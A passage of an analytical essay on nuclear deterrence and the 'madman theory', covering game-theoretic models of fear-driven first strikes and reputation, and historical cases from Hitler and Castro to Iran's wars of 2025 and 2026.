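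Years without an attack can also be evidence that the adversary is deterrable. Suppose q starts at 0.3, and an undeterrable adversary has a 20 per cent chance of attacking in any given year. After five quiet years, q falls to about 0.12. But the inference fails if the adversary is a patient fanatic who is still building his arsenal, because he would have stayed quiet too.

A deal might be less damaging than either course, but Baliga and Sjöström (2024) argue in *Causes of War* that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the sides have private information about the balance of power. Either side may also exploit a treaty later if nobody can enforce it.

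If both examples use the same scale, a government that estimates q at 0.3 should neither commit to retaliation nor strike first. It would have to rely on defences or on keeping weapons out of the adversary's hands. The gap between the two thresholds depends on the chosen numbers. If striking first meant a loss of 6 rather than 12, the threshold for a strike would be 0.2, and both policies would look worthwhile at q = 0.22.

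### Reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Ordinary governments can also become dangerous to each other through what Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. As in Schelling's example of a gunfight, each may strike only because it fears that the other is about to. He therefore warned that if a government is too capable of a surprise attack, its enemy may strike first to avoid losing its own weapons.

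A few fanatics can set off this fear among governments that have no wish to fight. In a hypothetical case, a large number of governments each face a rival they know nothing about. A few are fanatical and always strike. Each of the others strikes only if it thinks the chance of being struck is above its own threshold, and these thresholds are spread evenly from 10 to 60 per cent. Each threshold corresponds to Ellsberg's critical risk, the chance of an enemy attack at which striking becomes better than waiting.

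If 5 per cent of the governments are fanatics, an ordinary government that fears only the fanatics sees a 5 per cent chance of being struck. That is below everyone's threshold, so the ordinary governments stay at peace with one another.

If 12 per cent are fanatics, the most nervous 4 per cent of the ordinary governments decide to strike. The others can work this out and now see a 15.5 per cent chance of being struck, which leads more of them to strike. The rounds in the table are steps in this reasoning, and a government could go through all of them in an afternoon.

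| Round | Chance of being struck | Share of ordinary governments that strike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 4% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 11% |
| 3 | 21.7% | 23% |
| 4 | 32.6% | 45% |
| 5 | 51.8% | 84% |
| 6 | 85.6% | 100% |

By the end everyone strikes, although 88 per cent of the governments wanted peace and none of them has miscalculated.

The results at 5 and 12 per cent differ sharply because the lowest threshold is 10 per cent. If secure retaliatory forces raised the thresholds to between 30 and 80 per cent, the most nervous government would tolerate a 30 per cent risk, and a 12 per cent share of fanatics would not affect the others.

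Peace at 5 per cent also depends on what governments expect at the start. If a rumour convinced every government that it had a 20 per cent chance of being struck, the same spiral would follow and end with everyone striking. The tipping point is just under 16 per cent, and smaller scares die out.

The most cautious governments also matter. Suppose the thresholds run from 10 to 110 per cent, so a tenth of ordinary governments would not strike even if they were certain of being struck. With 12 per cent fanatics, the spiral now stops when about 27 per cent of all governments are striking. This is partly because the cautious governments hold back. The thresholds are also more spread out, so each increase in fear leads fewer additional governments to strike.

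### Baliga and Sjöström's models

The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström worked out a general version of this argument in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004). In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Almost every possible type of government would prefer that neither did, but a very small fraction would arm whatever the other side did. Under some conditions, an arms race is certain because it is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which each side does the best it can given what the other does.

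The payoffs are easier to follow in *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström 2011). Two leaders each choose a hostile or a peaceful act. If both are peaceful, each gets zero. A hostile act lowers a leader's payoff by c, which varies between leaders, and each knows only his own c. If only one leader is hostile, he also gains μ from taking the initiative, and the other loses d, which is larger than μ.

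A leader whose c is below μ is hostile whatever he expects, and one whose c is above d is always peaceful. A leader in between does what he expects the other to do. He chooses the hostile act when he thinks the chance of facing one is above

(c − μ) / (d − μ)

which is his personal threshold. If costs are spread evenly from zero up to some maximum, the result depends on whether that maximum is above d. The table takes μ = 1 and d = 10.

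| Highest possible cost | Always hostile | Always peaceful | Hostile in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 50% | 9% |
| 12 | 8% | 17% | 33% |
| 8 | 12.5% | none | everyone |

In the last row, a leader with a cost of 2 would keep the peace if he trusted his rival, but there is a 12.5 per cent chance that the rival is always hostile. Staying peaceful therefore has an expected loss of 1.25. The hostile act costs 2 and has an expected gain of 0.875, for a net loss of 1.125. He chooses the hostile act because its expected loss is smaller, and that frightens leaders with slightly higher costs.

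If no leader is always peaceful, even a tiny share of always-hostile leaders is enough to make everyone hostile. With μ = 0.08 and a highest cost of 8, this happens when only 1 per cent are always hostile. In the earlier example, 5 per cent were fanatics but everyone else stayed at peace, because there was a gap between the fanatics and the most nervous ordinary government. Baliga and Sjöström's thresholds start at zero, so there is always someone just short of being a fanatic who reacts to the slightest risk. Baliga and Sjöström note that an older model by Andrew Kydd, which allows only greedy states and states that seek security, has no such spiral. If greedy states are rare enough in that model, the others have no reason to arm.

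Real governments could resemble either model. Baliga and Sjöström's model better fits a crisis in which several leaders are already close to attacking, while Kydd's probably fits better if everyone except a few fanatics regards nuclear war as a catastrophe.

The models also assume that knowing one leader's type doesn't help predict the other's. Baliga and Sjöström think this is reasonable because the value of new weapons depends on things like prestige and domestic politics, which differ from country to country.

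The outbreak of the First World War has been cited as an example of mutual fear. The German war plan required the army to defeat France within six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilise. When Russia mobilised in July 1914, Germany attacked France despite Russian assurances that the mobilisation was not directed against Germany. Historians still argue about how much of the war came from fear and how much from ambition, and the model cannot settle the question.

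### When fear makes governments more careful

Fear spreads in these examples because a leader who expects an attack would rather attack too. If both sides have secure retaliatory forces, he may prefer to give way, since fighting back would be ruinous. Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, use the names of two standard games, calling the first situation a stag hunt and the second chicken. In a stag hunt, each side becomes more inclined to attack when it expects the other to attack, whereas in chicken each side wants to be aggressive only if the other backs down.

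Uncertainty about the other side can then reduce aggression. Suppose the gain from taking the initiative is 6, the loss from staying peaceful against a hostile rival is 2, and the highest cost of acting hostilely is 10. If every leader were sure that his rival would stay peaceful, 60 per cent would choose the hostile act. When they have to allow for the chance of a hostile rival, only about 43 per cent do. Leaders whose costs are below 2 are hostile in either case. A few fanatics in the population would make an opportunist more cautious, although they would not restrain each other.

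Whether a possible madman leads other governments to attack or hold back depends largely on what they would want to do if they knew an attack was coming.

### Talking before acting

Baliga and Sjöström found that conversation can sometimes prevent the spiral, even though nobody has to keep their word. This is surprising because every type of leader wants the other side to be peaceful and so has a reason to sound friendly. The result depends on a middle group of leaders who care most about matching what the other side does.

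Before acting, each leader calls himself a hawk or a dove. The most peaceful leaders say "dove", and so do the most aggressive, who hope to catch a trusting rival. Those in between say "hawk". If both say "hawk", each knows the other isn't among the most aggressive, and both keep the peace. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both turn hostile. If both say "dove", the peaceful leaders take the risk of trusting each other. When the most aggressive leaders are rare enough, almost every pair consists of two peaceful leaders, and the chance of conflict falls from certainty to nearly zero.

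Peaceful leaders can still be deceived. In 1935 Britain signed a naval agreement that limited Germany's fleet to 35 per cent of the size of Britain's. Baliga and Sjöström call Hitler's policy an "insincere dovish strategy" because he signed treaties he did not intend to respect. The British had worried that his true strength was hard to assess, but thought trusting him was worth the risk.

Talk cannot help if the danger is a faulty warning system, as in one of Schelling's models, where either side may attack because of a false alarm. Nor does it help if the advantage of striking first is so large that most leaders would attack a rival they knew to be peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström show that a third party who wants a war can also start one through talk alone, by inflaming the fear between two leaders who do not want it. They cite as an example the Israeli politician Ariel Sharon's visit to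 the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped set off the second Palestinian uprising.

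## Does it pay to seem indifferent to destruction?

A leader who wants to live may still gain by convincing others that he doesn't care whether he survives. If they believe him, they stop trying to threaten him and take his threats more seriously. This makes real indifference hard to recognise, because ordinary leaders have a reason to imitate it.

### Being hard to threaten

Schelling argued that clear thinking, good communications and control over one's own affairs can all be handicaps for someone facing a threat. A rich man could defeat an extortionist by breaking his own hand so that he can't sign cheques. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates, which gave pirates less reason to demand it. The secret ballot similarly leaves little reason to threaten voters, because they can't prove how they voted.

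These people are all sane, but apparent madness can bring the same advantage. Schelling had heard that patients in mental hospitals often seem to cultivate values that make them harder to discipline and better at coercing others. A patient who seems careless about injury, for example, can threaten to cut a vein. Schelling admitted he knew this only "at second hand", so it is only an anecdote. His general point, that it may be "perfectly rational to wish oneself not altogether rational", stands without it.

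### Ellsberg on blackmail and madness

*Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion*, by Casselman, retells an example from the first of Ellsberg's public lectures in Boston in March 1959, a series called *The Art of Coercion*. A woman passed a New York bank teller a note saying that the glass in front of him held acid, which she would throw in his face unless he gave her money. He handed over $3,420. Casselman sets the teller's loss at 20 if he pays, 100 if he refuses and she throws the acid, and 0 if he refuses and she does nothing. Paying is therefore the better choice if the chance that she would throw the acid after a refusal is above 20 per cent. This threshold is Ellsberg's critical risk, applied to a victim deciding whether to give in.

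If the punishment is terrible enough, a threat can work even when it is unlikely to be carried out. If the victim would lose 10,000 in a war and 20 by giving in, the critical risk, above which giving in is the better choice, is only 0.2 per cent. *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2019) summarises two ways for a blackmailer to exceed such a low threshold, which Ellsberg described in a later lecture on the political uses of madness. The blackmailer can seem so unpredictable that his victim thinks him "at least 1% likely to do anything". Or he can seem consistent but have strange values, such as complete indifference to the losses from a war. Ellsberg thought that Hitler had succeeded by actually being irrational.

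Ellsberg repeated two of the lectures at Henry Kissinger's Harvard seminar. He later told McManus that he had meant the theory as a warning about America's adversaries, not as advice to American leaders.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling also looked for a way a leader known to be sane could credibly threaten mutual destruction. If one of two men in a rowing boat threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, the danger is real even though he doesn't want to drown.

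In Schelling's purest example, a government sets up a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day, with a known chance of starting a total war. Nobody can switch it off until the enemy gives in. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent a week, each side would lose 1,000 in a war, and the enemy would lose 5 by giving in. The enemy's expected loss from each week of holding out is 10, so it should give in at once. If it does not, the total risk to both sides reaches about 10 per cent after ten weeks and 41 per cent after a year.

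Schelling defined brinkmanship as deliberately creating a risk of war that one does not fully control, and he called this kind of threat a "threat that leaves something to chance". He pictured the brink as a slope that gets steeper, where a climber may slip and drag down the enemy roped to him. He was less impressed by keeping an enemy guessing about whether one would choose to retaliate, because the enemy may guess correctly that one would rather not.

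Brinkmanship favours whoever minds disaster least. The box would put no pressure on an undeterrable adversary, who could leave his own box running without worry. It therefore doesn't solve the problem of such an adversary, and it gives an advantage to anyone who can convincingly pretend to be one.

Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, object that Schelling left out the people who make the decisions. Without an automatic doomsday machine, an accident leads to nuclear war only if a leader chooses it. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace and another was shot down over Cuba without Moscow's permission, but leaders on both sides could still choose how to respond.

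Pauly and McDermott identify three sources of risk: leaders may overreact to accidents, lose control of their own emotions, or misread the intentions behind acts that the other side's leader did not order. Loss of emotional control is the most relevant here, because a leader who normally values survival may act in a rage as if he did not. Ordinary anger can therefore make a nuclear threat believable without any reputation for madness. The argument is plausible, but the size of the risk is hard to estimate because no nuclear crisis has ended in nuclear war.

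### Imitating a stubborn player

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) showed how a small chance that a player is truly stubborn can benefit a player who is not. Its example was a chain of shops facing a series of competitors, but the same reasoning applies to governments.

Suppose ten challengers, one after another, can each try to seize a piece of a government's territory. A challenger gains 1 if the government gives way and loses 1 if it fights, so he stays away if he thinks a fight is more than 50 per cent likely. Compared with giving way, an ordinary government loses 1 by fighting and gains 3 by being left alone. A stubborn government always fights. Everyone initially thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that this government is stubborn.

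It is easiest to start with the last challenger and work backwards:

- **The tenth challenger.** An ordinary government has nobody left to impress, so it gives way. He stays away only if he thinks the government is more than 50 per cent likely to be stubborn.
- **The ninth.** An ordinary government may now fight in order to scare off the tenth. But if it always fought, a fight would reveal nothing about it. In equilibrium it fights just often enough that a fight raises the suspicion of stubbornness to 50 per cent. If the suspicion starts at 30 per cent, an ordinary government fights three times out of seven. The total chance of a fight is then 60 per cent, and the ninth challenger stays away. The same calculation shows that any suspicion above 25 per cent is enough.
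- **The earlier ones.** The suspicion needed halves with each step back, to 12.5 per cent for the eighth challenger and about 0.1 per cent for the first.

If challengers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the government is indifferent to destruction, the first four stay away. An ordinary government then gains 12 without fighting, whereas one known to be ordinary would gain nothing. The fifth challenger does challenge the government, and an ordinary government fights him about 31 per cent of the time.

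An observer therefore learns little from the first four rounds, because both types of government would have been left alone. Even a fight is ambiguous, since in the example with a 30 per cent suspicion it raises that figure only to 50 per cent. An imitator is most likely to reveal itself near the end, when it has less reputation left to protect, and in a nuclear rivalry that may be too late to help.

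The model also requires fights whose losses an ordinary government can bear. After an all-out nuclear war, few challengers would be left for a leader's reputation to deter, so he would have to build that reputation in smaller disputes and hope that his enemies expect the same behaviour in a nuclear crisis.

### Nixon's nuclear alert

President Richard Nixon named the madman theory. According to his aide H. R. Haldeman, Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe he might do anything to stop the war, and predicted that its leader, Ho Chi Minh, would be in Paris within two days "begging for peace". History News Network's *Did Thomas C. Schelling Invent the Madman Theory?* reports that Nixon admired Khrushchev because his reputation for rashness frightened people.

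In July 1969 Nixon warned Hanoi that he would use any means necessary unless peace talks made progress by 1 November. His staff planned a campaign of bombing and mining, and one planning paper included nuclear strikes on railway lines and mountain passes. Burr and Kimball (2015) write that Nixon abandoned the campaign in October, partly because of upcoming anti-war protests, and ordered a secret worldwide nuclear alert instead. The alert lasted from 13 to 30 October. American ships followed Soviet merchant vessels heading for North Vietnam, and in the last few days bombers flew with nuclear weapons on board. Burr and Kimball (2002), in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy*, explain that Soviet leaders were supposed to notice these measures without being alarmed, even though Nixon wanted to seem out of control.

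Burr and Kimball conclude that the alert changed neither Moscow's policy on Vietnam nor Hanoi's position in the talks. They found no evidence in Soviet memoirs that the leadership had noticed it. The Soviet navy did notice American ships in the Gulf of Aden, but the CIA saw no sign of acute concern.

Historians also disagree about what the alert was for. FAS's *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that State Department historians, who had full access to the classified record, found no definitive explanation. Nixon might have been trying to deter a Soviet attack on China. Haldeman's diary supports the Vietnam explanation, because it records Kissinger telling him during the alert that he was sending signals to "jar" the Soviets and North Vietnam.

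The commanders carrying out the alert did not know its purpose. Sagan and Suri found in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003) that officers resisted or ignored some orders and carried out others in ways that suited their own organisations. Because Soviet leaders may never have received the message, the episode is a poor test of whether seeming mad works. It is better evidence that such a message is hard to send through a large military bureaucracy.

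### Leaders with a reputation for madness

In *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus (2019) carried out the first large statistical test of the madman theory. An early version of the research (McManus, Gerard and colleagues, 2017) used news reports from 1986 to 2005 to identify leaders whom others saw as mad. McManus found that a reputation for madness harms general deterrence, which means discouraging challenges before a dispute begins. During a crisis, the reputation is sometimes harmful too, though it may help under certain conditions. She later corrected a coding error that affected all the main results, but most of the changes left her conclusions intact.

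The study probably cannot fully separate the effects of a leader's reputation from those of the behaviour that earned it. A leader who picks fights with his neighbours is likely to face more challenges whether or not newspapers call him mad.

The type of madness also matters. In *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, McManus distinguishes leaders who seem to have extreme values from those who don't seem to weigh consequences at all. Either kind of madness can seem confined to one issue or extend to everything. Her four case studies are leaders as their opponents saw them at the time:

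| | Confined to one issue | Extends to everything |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | Hitler in the 1938 crisis over the Sudetenland | Saddam Hussein |
| Does not weigh consequences | Khrushchev in the Berlin crisis | Muammar al-Qaddafi |

McManus argues that extreme values about a single issue are the most useful in bargaining. Hitler's opponents at first thought his extreme demands were limited to uniting Germans, and they gave him the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. She warns that other factors affected the outcomes in all four cases, so they illustrate her argument but do not prove it.

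Experiments give the theory somewhat more support. In five survey experiments, *Madman or Mad Genius* (Schwartz 2023) found that perceived madness gives a leader limited advantages over foreign adversaries but significantly hurts the leader politically at home. This could weaken the threat if the adversary expects domestic opposition to restrain the leader. People answering a survey also face none of the danger a government would face in a real crisis.

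Donald Trump has used the strategy unusually publicly. In 2019 he said people had called his approach to North Korea "crazy", and he credited it with bringing the country to the negotiating table. The Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026), an opinion article on his Iran policy, argues that he uses the strategy openly and regularly, whereas Nixon used it selectively and in secret. This openness may undermine the strategy, because an adversary who knows that a leader is using the madman theory has reason to think he is sane.

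### Broken promises and first strikes

A threat works only if the victim expects to be safer after giving in. Schelling noted that a threat of massive destruction must include an implicit promise not to destroy an enemy who complies. McManus's statistical analysis suggests that mad leaders fail to make this promise believable. CEIBS's *Crazy Like a Fox?*, a seminar abstract, explains that a reputation for madness makes a leader's threats more believable but his promises of peace less so, especially if the reputation is very strong.

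Extending the bank teller's choice shows why. The victim still loses 20 by giving in and 100 if attacked, but the blackmailer may now attack even after the victim gives in. As a third option, the victim can destroy the blackmailer's weapons first, at an expected loss of 40. The probabilities are illustrative.

| How the blackmailer seems | Chance of attack if refused | Chance of attack if obeyed | Expected loss from refusing | Expected loss from giving in | Victim's best choice |
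|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 0% | 10 | 20 | refuse |
| Obsessed with one issue | 50% | 5% | 50 | 25 | give in |
| Violent about everything | 60% | 45% | 60 | 65 | strike first |

The victim obeys the second blackmailer because doing so reduces the danger by 45 percentage points. Obeying the third reduces it by only 15, which is too little to justify giving in. The third blackmailer is more frightening than the second but gains nothing. He also gives the victim a reason to attack him, because his reputation has raised the victim's estimate of q, the probability that he is undeterrable, above the first-strike threshold described in the previous section.

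A leader who is only pretending to be mad could try to prevent such a strike by privately reassuring his enemy, but the more convincing the reassurance, the weaker his threat.

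## Have dictators and revolutionary regimes accepted their own destruction?

A leader can gain from seeming indifferent to destruction, so his speeches are weak evidence that he is. Better evidence comes from his private letters, recorded meetings and orders, and from what he did when he expected an enemy to overthrow him. On that evidence, Hitler in his last weeks and Fidel Castro in October 1962 came closest to accepting the destruction of their own countries. Most of the other leaders discussed here talked more recklessly than they acted.

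### Hitler

German chemists discovered the nerve agent tabun in 1936, and Germany later made about 12,000 tonnes of it. Hitler's regime murdered millions of people with gas, yet he never used nerve agents on the battlefield. In May 1943 Otto Ambros, a chemist at the company IG Farben, told him that the Allies probably knew about nerve agents and could outproduce Germany. Ambros was wrong, and the Allies had no nerve agents, but fear that they would retaliate with them may have helped to deter Hitler. He also had other reasons to hold back, because Allied bombers could reach German cities more easily than German bombers could reach Allied ones, and the German army relied on horses, which are hard to protect from gas. The surviving documents don't show which reason mattered most.

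By March 1945 Hitler no longer cared what happened to Germany. On 19 March he ordered the destruction of transport, communications, industry and supplies that the advancing Allies might use. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, had argued that the German people would need them after the war. By Speer's account, Hitler answered that if the war was lost the people were lost too, and that they had proved weaker than the nations of the east. He killed himself on 30 April. Bar writes that Hitler believed an inner voice, his "providence", was guiding his strategy, and that he blamed the Germans for the defeat because they had failed to live up to him.

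Speer toured the front persuading officers and regional party leaders to ignore the order. On 30 March he regained control over its implementation, and he let factory managers disable their plants by removing parts instead of blowing the plants up. Speer had good reason to exaggerate his role when he was on trial for his life at Nuremberg, and many factory owners and mayors needed no persuading. But the order is authentic, and much of what was supposed to be destroyed survived.

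By the end of the war, a threat to destroy Germany would have meant nothing to Hitler, yet he did not use Germany's nerve agents. In February 1945, after the bombing of Dresden, he had considered renouncing the Geneva Conventions, but his commanders advised against it. It is unclear whether they would have obeyed an order to use gas.

### Japan

Japan's leaders went to war with the United States in 1941 even though some of them thought their chances of winning were very low, according to Morgan's *Deterrence and the Contemporary Situation in the Middle East* (2002). American sanctions were running down Japan's oil, and its leaders expected soon to be too weak to fight. In Ellsberg's terms, the value of peace (W) had fallen so far that a probable defeat looked no worse than peace.

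In 1945 official Japanese slogans called for the "glorious death of the hundred million", meaning the whole nation, but the military planned to inflict such heavy losses on an invasion force that the Americans would offer better terms. On 9 August the six men who directed the war split evenly. Three would surrender if Japan could keep its emperor. The other three also wanted Japan to avoid occupation, disarm its own troops and try its own war criminals. Even these hard-liners were bargaining over what would survive. The emperor decided for surrender, and the army minister, Korechika Anami, refused to join the officers who seized the palace grounds to stop the surrender.

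The destruction of cities may not have been what persuaded Japan's six leaders to surrender. Wilson, in *The Myth of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), notes that American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities in the spring and summer of 1945, but the records of the leaders' discussions contain only two comments on the bombing campaign, one in May and one at the August meeting on surrender. He argues that the Soviet declaration of war mattered more than the atomic bombs, which gave the leaders a face-saving excuse for defeat. Other historians, including Sadao Asada and Richard Frank, give the bombs more weight.

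Wilson goes much further and concludes that threats to cities give little leverage. He notes, for example, that the Thirty Years War went on for 17 years after an army burned Magdeburg in 1631. His examples suggest that rulers can tolerate huge civilian losses, as Jackson and Morelli's biased leader would. They are weaker evidence about deterrence, because a government that keeps fighting after losing its cities might never have started the war if it had known it would lose them.

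### Mao and Castro

In November 1957 Mao Zedong told a meeting of communist parties in Moscow that a nuclear war might kill a third or even half of the world's 2.7 billion people. He said the survivors would live in a socialist world and the population would recover. According to Khrushchev's memoirs, the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný complained that Mao was prepared to lose 300 million of his 600 million people, while Czechoslovakia had only 12 million.

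China had no nuclear weapons then, so Mao had an obvious reason to belittle them. He acted more cautiously than he talked. When his artillery shelled the Nationalist-held island of Jinmen in 1958, he ordered the gunners not to fire on American ships. When China tested its first bomb in 1964, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first. In 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet border patrol, a serious gamble, but China agreed to talks after Soviet officials hinted at a nuclear strike. That October, Mao and most of the other leaders left Beijing because they feared an attack.

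Castro's case is more troubling, because he made his proposal in private. On the night of 26 October 1962, he expected an American attack within about three days. He wrote to Khrushchev that if the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, the Soviet Union must not let them launch the first nuclear strike. He wrote that such an invasion would be the moment to eliminate the danger for ever, however terrible the solution. Khrushchev understood this as a request to start a nuclear war, and replied that communists did not fight imperialism in order to die. Castro answered that he had meant a strike only after an invasion had begun.

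Fidel Castro took decades to disown his recommendation, made during the Cuban missile crisis, that the Soviet Union launch a nuclear strike on the United States if it invaded Cuba. At a conference in Havana in 1992, he told Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the crisis, that he had expected an invasion to lead to nuclear war and Cuba to disappear. In 2010 the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg asked him whether his recommendation still seemed logical, and he said it had not been worth it.

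Castro seems to have put the cause of world socialism above his country's survival. He also believed that an American invasion was coming anyway, so he was choosing between two disasters. He could not act on his choice because Soviet officers held the warheads. In November, partly because of Castro's attitude, the Soviet envoy Anastas Mikoyan decided to take home about a hundred short-range nuclear weapons that the United States did not know were there, which ensured that Castro would never control them.

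### Saddam Hussein

Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population, and it still had them when the United States led a coalition to drive it out of Kuwait in January 1991. President George H. W. Bush had warned Saddam not to use chemical or biological weapons, support terrorism or destroy Kuwait's oil wells. Saddam fired about 40 missiles at Israel, all with conventional warheads, but he set fire to more than 600 oil wells despite the warning.

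Morgan argues that using chemical weapons would have made Saddam's removal certain, while holding back gave him a chance of surviving. Iraqi records that American forces captured in 2003 are consistent with this. In a recording from about January 1991, Saddam told his officials to have chemical and biological warheads ready but to treat them as a last resort. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, reported that he had given missile commanders authority to fire them if a nuclear attack hit Baghdad. It also reported that he thought these weapons had kept the coalition from marching on Baghdad, so each side may have deterred the other.

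Morgan warned in 2002 that a new war to remove Saddam would take away his reason for not using weapons of mass destruction. He recommended threatening Saddam's life only if he used them. The 2003 invasion might have tested the warning, but Iraq no longer had a usable stockpile. Morgan also thought Saddam was somewhat attracted to a heroic death. When American soldiers found him hiding in a hole in December 2003, he had a pistol but surrendered without using it.

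### North Korea

According to North Korean propaganda, the former ruler Kim Jong Il promised to destroy the earth if his country lost a war, because an earth without North Korea would be no use. In September 2022 North Korea passed a similar-sounding law, which requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces.

The law makes sense as a way to protect Kim Jong Un. South Korea has openly planned to kill the North's leaders in a war, and Kim is more likely to survive if his enemies believe that killing him would not prevent retaliation. Nobody outside North Korea knows whether a system for automatic retaliation exists or who would fire the missiles.

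An automatic North Korean response to an attack on Kim Jong Un could start a war by mistake, for instance after a false report of such an attack. Narang and Sagan (2022), in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, argue that North Korea may doubt that its small arsenal would survive an American first strike, which would give Kim a reason to fire early in a crisis.

### The claim that Iran is a "martyr state"

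People who call Iran a martyr state mean that its rulers would accept, or even welcome, national destruction for religious reasons. In August 2006 the historian Bernard Lewis wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that he did not think fear of mutual assured destruction (MAD) would restrain a nuclear-armed Iran. Israel National News quotes his conclusion that for people who expect the end of time, MAD "is not a constraint; it is an inducement".

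According to The American Spectator's *Iran and MAD*, Lewis found part of his evidence in an Iranian schoolbook. It was a passage by Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the founder of the Islamic Republic, that treats both victory and martyrdom as success. Lewis also suggested that Iran might do something catastrophic on 22 August 2006, which matched a holy date in the Islamic calendar, but nothing happened.

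In Hudson Institute's *The Case for Bombing Iran*, the commentator Norman Podhoretz interpreted President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's talk of wiping Israel off the map as a plan to use nuclear weapons. Michael Oren, Israel's ambassador to Washington, reported that some Israeli experts believed Iran's leaders might sacrifice half their people to eradicate Israel.

The best-known rebuttal is Andrew Grotto's *Is Iran a Martyr State?* (2009). Its main point, as relayed in Scoblete's *How Bad Arguments About Iran Spread* (2013), is that no government in recorded history has willingly followed a policy it knew would directly cause its own destruction. Grotto thought the claim that Iran would be the first needed a great deal of evidence, but he found that people had mostly just repeated it. His generalisation is strong but narrow. It does not cover Japan's leaders in 1941, who expected to lose but did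 not know they would, or Castro, who proposed a policy that he had no power to carry out.

Daniel Larison raises more specific objections in *Revisiting The Martyr-State Myth*, published in The American Conservative. The alarming quotations came largely from President Ahmadinejad, but the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had much more power and had issued a religious ruling against using nuclear weapons. Larison also argues that Iran was militarily weaker than its enemies and wanted to deter them, and that the many other leaders of the state would never permit a suicidal first strike.

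The ruling was probably the weakest part of this case even before Khamenei's death, because Iran's jurists could use Bar's "escape valve" to set it aside to preserve the regime.

In Iran's war with Iraq from 1980 to 1988, Khomeini was willing to sacrifice enormous numbers of Iranians, but he stopped when the war endangered the state. Ariane Tabatabai, in *How Does Religion Really Influence Iranian Nuclear Policy*, traces to this war the idea that martyrdom governs Iran's decisions, which she rejects. Iran sent lightly armed volunteers, some of them children, in mass attacks on Iraqi positions, and Khomeini kept fighting for six years after Iraqi forces had withdrawn from most of the land they had taken. But in 1988, when his commanders reported that they could not win without years of rebuilding, he accepted a ceasefire and compared it to drinking poison.

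### Iran's wars of 2025 and 2026

For years after that, Iran usually limited its retaliation. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's military and nuclear facilities, and the United States joined in. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, but it answered the American strikes with a single missile attack, announced in advance, on an air base in Qatar. A ceasefire followed almost at once. The Washington Institute notes that this contradicted predictions of massive retaliation and all-out war.

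Iran's handling of its nuclear programme also suggests that its leaders responded to threats. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) describes how officials publicly praised the country's ability to build a bomb, which at first seemed to discourage American pressure. As Iran's other forces weakened during 2024, the leaders concluded that showing off the programme might invite an attack.

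In the war that began on 28 February 2026, by contrast, Israeli strikes killed Khamenei on the first day, and American and Israeli leaders called for the overthrow of the regime. Iran attacked Israel, American bases and several Gulf states, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, causing a global fuel crisis. Its retaliation made it more enemies, as several of the Gulf states then attacked it. Geo News' *The Iranian leaders martyred in Israeli-US war* (2026), an AFP report, recounts that air strikes killed a whole tier of leaders and that Iran quickly replaced them and kept fighting.

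Supporters of the martyr-state view can point to this defiance. Manara Magazine's *The War Against Iran* (2026) argues that Iranian commanders, both secular and religious, accept ideas of sacrifice and martyrdom to varying degrees, and that threats of "obliteration" would not move them. It still expected their determination to be rational in military terms. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post argues that the regime is harder to deter because it can present survival as proof of God's protection and defeat as martyrdom. This account fits both outcomes, so it doesn't predict what Iran will do, but if believers accept it, the regime will lose less support at home after a defeat.

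Other parts of Iran's conduct fit the rebuttals better. Iran accepted a ceasefire in April and, in June, signed a memorandum to end the war. Chatham House's *Iran’s calculus* reports that Iran's Supreme National Security Council approved the memorandum under military pressure. Chatham House describes Iran's new policy as taking risks it used to avoid and seeming unpredictable, while trying to control escalation. Less than a month after the signing, Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait and the ceasefire collapsed.

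The strategy also had a real chance of working. Nineteen weeks into the war, Shuker and Milburn (2026) judged in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* that Iran was dictating the terms of peace. High fuel prices helped make the war unpopular in the United States, and President Trump's party lost control of Congress in November. In early December the regime was still in power, although fighting in the region and the crisis in the strait continued.

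Bucy (2026), in *Tehran is a Different Beast Now*, gives the most convincing explanation of the change since 2025. Bucy, a former CIA analyst, argues that the killings probably persuaded the surviving leaders that they were "dead men walking". In his account, they are trying to survive, but they saw little to gain from caution and decided that only an aggressive policy could make their enemies stop threatening the regime, even if it brought the regime close to destruction. He admits that working out what Iran's leaders think is "often more art than science".

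Attempts to kill leaders can weaken deterrence by making a leader's death depend less on what he does. Suppose a commander values his life at 100. If he will be safe as long as he does nothing, a threat of certain death in retaliation puts all 100 at risk. If he thinks his enemies have an 80 per cent chance of killing him whatever he does, the same threat puts only 20 at risk, even though he fears death as much as before.

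Iran fought harder in 2026 than in 2025, though the regime's religion was the same, so religion alone does not explain the difference. The aims of Iran's enemies had changed, and so had Iran's leaders. Bucy thinks the loss of Khamenei's natural caution strengthened the military hard-liners around his son and successor, Mojtaba.

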